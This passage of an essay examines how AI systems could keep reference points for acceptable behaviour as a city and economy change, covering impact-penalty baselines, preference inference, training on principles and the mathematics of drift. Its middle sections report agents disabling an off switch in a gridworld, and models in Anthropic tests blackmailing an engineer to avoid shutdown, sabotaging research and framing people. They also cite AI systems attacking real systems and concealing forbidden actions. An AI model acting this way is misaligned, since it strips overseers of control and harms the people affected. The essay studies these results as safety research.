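|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The city on the manager's first day | The manager gains by blocking other people's changes, including welcome ones |
| Inaction | The city as it would be had the manager never acted | The manager may gain by undoing its own good work, and the comparison depends on years of simulation |
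| Stepwise inaction | The city as it would be had the manager skipped its latest action | Everything others have changed so far becomes the new normal |

With the first baseline, the manager might close a street to stop a new minibus service because the service didn't exist on the manager's first day. With the second baseline, it might clear a jam on a bridge, collect its points and let the jam form again. It would also have to simulate five years of the different decisions fleets would have made if the city had never had a manager, and nobody could check the result.

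The stepwise baseline is the best of the three for a changing world. It stays current without retraining, and it penalizes the manager only for its own actions. But it gives no protection against harm that several systems cause together. Suppose the manager and the three fleets' systems would each send 200 vehicles an hour down a quiet street that can carry 400. The fleets would fill the street even if the manager sent none, so the manager's penalty is zero. By the same calculation, each fleet's penalty is also zero, although the four together have congested the street.

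The comparison also works only if inaction is fairly safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A city that has come to depend on its manager is in the same position. If vehicles stop when they receive no instructions, a moment of inaction blocks every junction. An ambulance would then be stuck anyway, so the manager can delay it without penalty. The more the city relies on the manager, the more harm the manager can do without penalty. A better default, such as running the signals on fixed timings, would help, but somebody would have to decide what default is safe for this year's traffic.

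The choice of baseline can also affect whether people can switch an agent off. In another gridworld, an agent could disable its off switch to finish its task. No agent with the starting-state baseline did so. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for lost options disabled the switch, while those penalized for any difference from the baseline mostly left it alone. However, penalizing any difference also discourages improvements.

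### Preferences that the city already shows

A baseline treats wanted and unwanted changes alike. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) tried to tell them apart by inferring people's preferences from the state of the world they have shaped. In their main example, a robot enters a room where a woman has been walking about and finds a fragile vase still intact in the middle. Most routes through the room would have broken the vase, so she probably took care to avoid it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the same reasoning to a spotless carpet, which suggests that people have been walking around it.

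Their algorithm goes through the paths Alice might have taken to find which preferences would make the present state of the room most likely, then adds those preferences to the robot's instructions. In their gridworlds, the robot spared the vase without being told to. It also picked apples after finding some in a basket by the trees, and it put a new battery in a toy train because one battery was already gone and the train was still running. A robot with the relative-reachability penalty also spared the vase, but it didn't pick apples, and the penalty discouraged it from using the battery.

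A calculation for the city shows how much this method depends on people having shaped the world. Suppose a street outside a school has stayed free of through traffic for five years. If residents care about this, the chance that it stays that way is 95% each year, or 77% over five years. If they don't care, the chance is 50% a year, or 3% over five. Five years without through traffic are about 25 times as likely if residents care, which is strong evidence that they do.

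Now suppose the fleets avoid the street for an unrelated reason, such as a gap in their maps. Even if nobody cares, the street now has a 90% chance of staying quiet each year, and a 59% chance of staying quiet for all five years. Five quiet years are only 1.3 times as likely if residents care, so they are hardly evidence that residents do.

A manager that knew about the maps would only learn less, but one that still assumed people had shaped the streets would draw false conclusions, such as inferring from empty cars circling at midnight that residents like them. Shah and colleagues' algorithm must be given knowledge of how the world works in advance, and they say that without it, it is hard to tell whether people created a given feature. In a city full of AI systems, that knowledge would have to include how much of each feature the fleets caused.

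Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference in a changing world, because it starts from the state the robot finds. The toy train example is some evidence against this. A simple penalty for any change made the robot immediately break the train to keep it in place. With Shah and colleagues' algorithm, the robot let the train run, because the train's position did not help explain Alice's choices. But the algorithm had an exact model of how the train moved.

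*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of the unrealistic assumptions. Its system learned to simulate the past and could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot in action. But the snapshot still came from one agent performing the skill as well as possible, which isn't true of a street that several fleets and thousands of residents have shaped.

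The method also misses anything that people enjoy without having worked for it. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people want in the atmosphere but did nothing to put there, so the algorithm would not infer the preference. In the city of 2021, the streets were quiet at 3 a.m. mainly because drivers were asleep. Residents may have valued that quiet highly without doing anything to protect it. It is one of the first things automation would take away, because software can run all night.

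The city could apply the method to a snapshot from 2021, which mostly shows things people made. That would restore the premise, but the inferred preferences would have the same gaps as those inferred from any other frozen record.

### What people would want without AI

Using a frozen record holds people to what they thought in 2021, even though they would have changed their minds about some things without any AI. The city could instead try to follow what residents would do or approve of now if AI had not influenced them. AI can't contaminate this reference, which excludes its influence by definition. The reference still allows for new children, new evidence and ordinary changes of heart. Of the four, it comes closest to what people usually want from a reference.

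The difficulty is that nobody can observe it. Suppose the city wants to know what share of residents would accept deliveries at night. Surveys up to 2021 put the figure at 30% and rising by about one percentage point a year. That estimate of the trend might easily be off by a point a year, and ordinary events add an unpredictable change of about two points each year. The typical forecast error after t years is then the square root of 4t + t², in percentage points.

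| Years since 2021 | Best estimate | Typical error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 2 points | 27–35% |
| 5 | 35% | 7 points | 22–48% |
| 10 | 40% | 12 points | 17–63% |

After ten years, the city can't tell whether most residents would have accepted night deliveries. It also can't correct the estimate with a new survey, because by then AI systems have influenced everyone who answers it.

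Models with early cutoffs can show how such forecasts decay, because the future they had to predict has since happened. Levine and colleagues gave their model short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how surprising each one was to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The levelling off may just mean that the model's expectations were already of little use by then. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, stresses that researchers should compare such a rise with results from a control model, in case later texts are harder for any model to predict. Researchers cannot run even this check on forecasts of a world without AI.

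Comparison groups can help for a while. Yakura and colleagues used words that ChatGPT doesn't favour to estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. The city could likewise turn the manager off in a few random districts for a week and compare them with the rest. This is practical and would show what streets are like without the manager, but it would leave in most of AI's influence, because fleets, navigation apps and chatbots also affect what residents want. To remove all of those, the city would need a district that no AI had touched, and none is left.

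Some questions also have no answer in a world without AI. For example, the fleets might start bidding against one another for green lights. The imagined city has no fleets, so its residents have no opinion about the auction. The real city would have to imagine people who know all about today's streets but haven't been influenced by them. It could approximate them by asking a panel of residents to live without AI assistants for a month while human experts explain how the auction works. That seems well worth trying, at least for large decisions. But the panel members have already lived with automated traffic for years, and whoever explains the auction will influence their verdict. They would be making a new human judgment about a new situation rather than discovering what people would have thought without AI's influence.

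Even a perfect estimate of the views people would have reached without AI would have the drawback that Carroll and colleagues identified, which is that AI could never improve on those views. Suppose automated traffic showed residents that streets can be safe enough for children to play in, and they began to want such streets. The city would have to ignore that wish unless residents would have formed it without AI.

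### Principles and reasons

The case for principles is that reasons can outlast the habits they once justified. The street without a signal is an easy problem for anyone who knows that it had none because people could cross without one. A manager that understood this would see that evenly spaced traffic no longer left gaps long enough to cross, and it would ask the fleets to leave a longer gap every half minute. Likewise, the clerks' reason for phoning suppliers remained sound after voice cloning made the calls worthless.

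We don't yet know how well training can give a model reasons rather than habits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this directly in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed models in fictional dilemmas where misbehaving would help them reach a goal. For example, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers then gave it various kinds of further training.

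| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows of figures are the most relevant here. The situations and actions were much the same in both, so most of the improvement probably came from the explanations. In the last row, the training carried over to a different kind of situation. In the training text, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, while in the test the AI had to act. The content of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should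 behave and why. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of tests, almost as often as with no further training.

Training on near-copies of the test gave good scores on the test but hardly improved the model's behaviour on broader audits, where the small set of advice did better. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

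Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that written principles affect what a model learns from examples. They first trained models on documents discussing a specification of good behaviour, then gave them examples to imitate. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents discussed different specifications. A manager could face the same ambiguity. Records of drivers pulling over for ambulances fit both the rule "give way to sirens" and the rule "get sick people to hospital quickly", but only the second rule gives a reason to pull over for a driverless taxi that has no siren and is carrying someone having a heart attack.

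But Anthropic's own researchers don't expect such training to carry over dependably. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The results from Kutasov and colleagues are compatible with this. They showed that some methods carry over much better than others, and cautioned that their tests couldn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. One of their findings illustrates Lindsey's point. In a test involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, and a city would very likely give its traffic manager another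 name.

Evidence from other failures is also encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, and there is no benchmark for whatever problems arise when three fleets start bidding for green lights.

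*Broadening the training set for alignment* explains the difference with a network that learns to recognise forks. Testing it on a new fork of a similar design is a small step from its training. Testing it on a wooden fork with two tines, photographed from below through a glass table, is a much larger one. The essay argues that most evaluations are like the first test, while training a chatbot and hoping it will generalise to running the world is like the second. Moving from advice about dilemmas to action in similar dilemmas is probably somewhere in between. Running a city's traffic is a larger step than that, and each year of rapid change makes it larger.

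Even a model that had fully absorbed a principle would need to know what the principle requires in new conditions. "People come before empty vehicles" doesn't settle what to do when an empty car is on its way to collect a child from hospital, or when a fleet pays people to ride in its cars to get them priority. Someone has to decide such cases, and in Anthropic's training, Claude did much of this work, writing the advice and revising it to fit the constitution. People chose the principles, but Claude supplied most of the examples of what they mean. AI can therefore influence a reference of this kind through interpretation, even if the wording never changes.

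A principle such as "let people cross within half a minute" also doesn't provide the probability distribution that the quantilizer's guarantee and the KL penalty both need. To set a numerical limit on the manager, the city would have to turn its principles into a range of acceptable signal timings and assign each timing a probability. Those timings would depend on how this year's vehicles behave, so the city would have to work them out again when the fleets changed their spacing.

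## How fast can the world change before no reference keeps up?

New human judgments arrive in time to keep a reference useful only if the world doesn't change too much between one usable record and the next.

### How much of the past to keep

Suppose the payments firm wants to know what share of its suppliers' deliveries arrive on time, and the true share is drifting. Five years of records would give a precise estimate of an average that no longer holds. Last week's records would be current, but there would be too few of them. A simple formula describes the trade-off:

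error = 1/√n + Δ × n

Here n is the number of most recent records the firm uses. The first term is noise, and for a share near one half it roughly equals the 95% margin of error that pollsters quote. Δ is the most the true share can move from one record to the next, so the oldest record in the window is out of date by at most Δ × n. (Most of the window is newer, which makes the formula a little pessimistic.)

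Each extra record lowers the noise by about 1/(2n√n) and raises the second term by Δ. The error is smallest when these are equal, at n = 1/∛(4Δ²). Putting that back into the formula gives

smallest error ≈ 1.89 × ∛Δ

| Records used | Error if Δ = 0.000001 | Error if Δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.126 | 0.19 |
| 630 | 0.040 | 0.67 |
| 6,300 | 0.019 | over 1 |
| 63,000 | 0.067 | over 1 |

The best achievable error is about 0.019 with the slower drift and 0.19 with drift a thousand times as fast. The cube root also appears in a 1998 result by Long about learning families of yes-or-no rules, where the error grows with the cube root of the product of Δ and a measure of how flexible the rules are. No method can improve on that cube root in the worst case, as Mazzetto and Upfal explain in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023), which also describes Long's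 result. A reference with eight times the flexibility, perhaps because it treats many kinds of supplier separately, would have about twice the error.

Δ is drift per record, so the same yearly drift gives a larger Δ for decisions made less often. Suppose the shares for two kinds of decision each move by 10 percentage points a year. If the firm makes the first kind 100,000 times a year, Δ is 0.000001 and the best window is the last 23 days. If it makes the second kind 100 times a year, Δ is 0.001 and the best window is the last seven or eight months, with ten times the error.

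Gradual change is therefore too fast to keep the error within 0.05 if the share moves by more than one percentage point per 540 records. For the decision that comes up 100 times a year, the limit is about one point every five years. Halving the permitted error would require the drift to be eight times slower.

However, the smallest possible error rises gradually as drift speeds up. If drift became ten times as fast, that error would only a little more than double, but the firm would have to shorten its window to reach that minimum. If it kept using 6,300 records while Δ rose from 0.000001 to 0.00001, its error would be about 0.076 instead of 0.041.

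### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

Nobody knows Δ in practice, but Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose a window without estimating it. Their method compares the latest record with the latest two, then the latest two with the latest four, and so on, doubling the window as long as chance could explain the difference. When the difference is too large to be chance, the older records must come from a different state of the world, so the method keeps only the newer ones.

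With high probability, the method's error is provably within a constant factor of what the best window would have given, apart from a very small extra term. If nothing has changed, the method uses at least half of the record. The constant may be large, since the proof multiplies the noise by 21. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) adapts the approach to the frequencies of separate outcomes, such as phoning, holding and paying, and can give a tighter guarantee.

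These proofs assume that the records are independent, which is doubtful when suppliers and thieves are responding to the firm's own assistant.

### When each choice shows only its own result

The firm sees every delivery, so deliveries are easy to learn from. The best action is harder to learn because when the firm checks a supplier by phone, it doesn't find out how well the new verification app would have worked.

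Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, study this problem with a gambler who chooses among slot machines whose average payouts change. V is the total change, found by adding up the largest change in any machine's average payout at each step. Regret is how much less the gambler wins than someone who always knows which machine is currently best. Over T rounds with a given number of machines, even the best strategy has a worst-case regret that grows as

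V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Dividing by T gives an average loss per round that grows as the cube root of V/T. Leaving out constant factors, if V is 1 however long the game lasts, the average loss is 0.1 over 1,000 rounds and 0.01 over a million. But if V rises by 1 every 1,000 rounds, the average loss stays at 0.1. When the world changes at a steady rate, more experience need not bring the average loss to zero.

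The proof uses an opponent who divides the game into blocks. In each block, the opponent secretly picks one machine at random and makes it slightly better than the rest. The advantage is so small that the block ends before any strategy can reliably find the better machine, and nothing the gambler learned helps in the next block. Real change is rarely designed to defeat a strategy, so the firm may well do better than the worst case.

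Besbes and colleagues note that change also makes exploration more valuable, because an option that was poor last year may be good now. But a KL penalty or a quantilizer that holds a payments assistant close to old behaviour makes it hard for the assistant to try the unusual actions that would show the reference is out of date.

### Following people who keep moving

Hardt's model of training on mixed data assumes that people stay where they are. The calculation below, which is new and not one of Hardt's theorems, extends the model to people who move by the same distance, d, each round.

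The starting point is the same equation as before, where λ is the synthetic share of the training data:

next model = (1 − λ) × people + λ × current model

While the developer trains the next model, people move by d. The new gap is therefore λ times the old gap, plus d. It stops growing when

gap = d / (1 − λ)

With no synthetic data, the model ends up d behind people because it learned from them as they were a round ago. It ends up about 1.5d behind with 35% synthetic data and 10d behind with 90%.

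If the wait people consider fair for a small supplier fell by five days a year for ten years, from 60 days to 10, a model retrained every year on 35% synthetic data would end up favouring a wait of about 18 days. With 90% synthetic data, it would favour about 43 days.

Retraining more often reduces the lag. If 90% of the data is synthetic, a model retrained yearly eventually reflects people as they were ten years ago, while one retrained monthly reflects people as they were ten months ago. This only works if the human share stays at 10%. A month's data also contain a twelfth as many human judgments as a year's, so the estimate is more current but noisier, which is the same trade-off as in choosing a window.

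Keeping all old data protects rare cases, but it is a poor way to track people as they change. The table assumes that the model starts with no gap and that the starting pool is as large as one round's additions.

| Synthetic share of new data | Fresh mixture, after 10 rounds | Fresh mixture, eventually | All data kept, after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1d | 1d | 5.9d |
| 35% | 1.5d | 1.5d | 7.0d |
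| 90% | 6.5d | 10d | 9.4d |

The gaps in the last column keep growing, in the long run by d/(1 + s) each round, where s is the human share of the new data. If all the data are human, the gap approaches half the length of the record, which is the average age of its contents. A developer could reduce the gap by giving newer data more weight while keeping the old data for rare cases.

### Sudden breaks and slow judgments

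The window and lag formulas assume that the world changes in small steps. Gower-Winter and colleagues distinguish this gradual drift from abrupt drift, where the process generating the data changes all at once. After an abrupt change, only new records are useful, and the firm needs about 400 of them to reduce the error to 0.05. If such changes come more often than every 400 records, the error never falls to that level.

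The slot-machine model allows sudden changes, but it measures only the total loss and caps the loss in each round at 1. A single payment that bankrupted the firm would therefore hardly affect the average.

Rare harms also take time to show up. At the invented fraud rate for cloned voices, the firm would handle an average of 200 phoned requests, over about five weeks, before the first fraud. The real supplier would call about six weeks after that. No statistical method could have warned the firm much sooner from its own records, although a news report about voice cloning could have.

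The most important thing the formulas leave out is the time people need to form a judgment, since they treat each human verdict as available immediately. When the firm's managers first hear of 90-second loans between payment assistants, they can give an answer that afternoon, but they may need to watch such loans succeed and fail for a year before their answer is worth copying. If the loans have become something else by then, no window contains a considered verdict on current practice. Asking more people doesn't solve this, because their answers would be just as hasty. For such judgments, change is too fast when practices are replaced before people can make up their minds about them.

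### A century of progress in a decade

Forecasts of the pace differ widely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI will more likely than not drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect that decade to begin soon after AI systems can collectively match human researchers, which they thought would happen within two decades and possibly much sooner.

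Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, as developers train more capable models and run more copies of them. Making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, or roughly double every year. This figure allows for later discoveries being harder to make and for researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

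One objection is that research also needs laboratory equipment and slow experiments, such as drug trials that take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly even if other fields didn't, and that abundant AI labour would make each experiment more informative. To allow for physical limits, they also raise the growth in research effort they require by another factor of ten, which is still far below the growth they forecast. Their argument is weakest in assuming that this allowance is large enough, since nobody has seen research with almost unlimited thinking and scarce experiments.

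They expect some things to speed up more than others, and this unevenness matters most for a reference. If technology moved ten times as fast and people didn't, people would in effect be awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions have fixed schedules too. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on the first COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results.

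### Why adoption may be slow

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect AI's effects to be slow and gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. They argue that AI affects society only after a long series of steps. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, lists four: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Adaptation includes changes to organisations and laws, which can take decades. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious.

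They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

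Their essay also contains a counterexample. Use of the reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI changed the default so that GPT-5 chose a model automatically, even though people hadn't changed their habits. A firm's situation can therefore change suddenly when a vendor updates software that the firm and its suppliers already use, even though reorganising the firm itself may take years.

Self-improving AI is a central issue for some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that if AI could improve itself, its capabilities might outrun every forecast based on past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better design doesn't remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation and the need for cooperation, but they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects that arrive gradually at first can still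 be unlike those of any earlier technology.

Slow economic growth wouldn't rule out rapid change either. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) summarises a paper by Jones in which AI advances rapidly but its effect on total growth looks modest for years, perhaps a couple of decades.

The disagreement that matters most for references is whether technology has to wait for institutions. A hospital can't change how it treats patients until its staff, insurers and regulators have adapted. But thieves can clone a voice without anyone's approval, and a few of them are enough to make a voice on the phone unreliable proof of who is calling. Slow adoption therefore protects a reference more from changes that need broad cooperation than from misuse.

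### Capabilities in 2026

The newest evidence mostly concerns capabilities. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses data that OpenAI published on 13 of its models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The data measure how well each model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The metric is loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

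That seems to support MacAskill and Moorhouse, but the cause is uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests the ordinary explanation that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. If so, the slope after February reflects one company catching up.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad capability indices show no break in trend to match the one in loss. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

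Capabilities sped up earlier, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, according to three of four metrics from the research group Epoch AI. In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Separate one-time gains like these would look quite different from a process that keeps accelerating itself.

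There is direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, though. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) uses an earlier METR assessment of Anthropic to conclude that better AI labour has already about doubled the pace of progress without running short of computing power for experiments. Davidson takes this as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because computing power could still become the bottleneck. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also accepts that self-improvement is real, but denies that it leads to a sudden takeoff.

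Two entries in METR's *Notes* (2026) show how far output can exceed useful results. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In one entry, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies their productivity has more than doubled. According to the other, software maintainers would have rejected about half the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automated tests.

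So far, AI capabilities have advanced much faster than the economy has changed, and the effects on GDP and total employment remain small. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the present, but it is weak evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, because their decade starts only once AI matches human researchers. Some individual signals have changed very quickly. Tailored cover letters, for example, lost much of their value to employers within weeks. An engineer would learn more from measuring drift in the signals a reference depends on than from either forecast.

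### Slowing the change itself

If human judgment can't speed up enough, the alternative is to slow down what people have to judge. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's loss data partly to give AI companies a shared measure for pacing their work. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how the proposal would work. Each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

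Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. According to Lorica, two of Anthropic's concerns are that companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit on loss alone would not have registered the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3.

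A government could also limit how fast AI capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, which would let the government require such limits. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall as much in those 18 months as in more than ten years at the earlier pace.

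The end of a pause could also leave a reference outdated. If companies kept improving their methods while a limit held, they might release several years of progress at once when it lifted. That sudden change would be harder to track than gradual drift. If gw is right about OpenAI's delayed pretraining work, something similar has already happened by accident. Raising the limit in small steps would reduce this risk.

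A cap on capabilities also wouldn't stop society from changing, because firms would keep adopting the models they already had and thieves would keep finding uses for them. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework suggests acting at deployment instead, where a regulator or customer can slow one use without slowing all of them. Slowing a use does little about people who ignore the rules, but it can give everyone else time to see how a new practice works.

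Delay has serious downsides. MacAskill and Moorhouse think rapid progress could bring much longer healthy lives, material abundance and better tools for cooperation, and they don't claim that a fast transition would be worse than a slow one. Conversable Economist notes that AI may speed up research on diseases such as cancer even while growth looks ordinary. A general slowdown of several years could deprive people who are ill now of a treatment.

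Narrower delays do less harm. For example, the city could limit a new driverless service to one district for six months. People elsewhere would get cheaper journeys later, but some residents would have lived with the service before the traffic manager had to treat it as normal.
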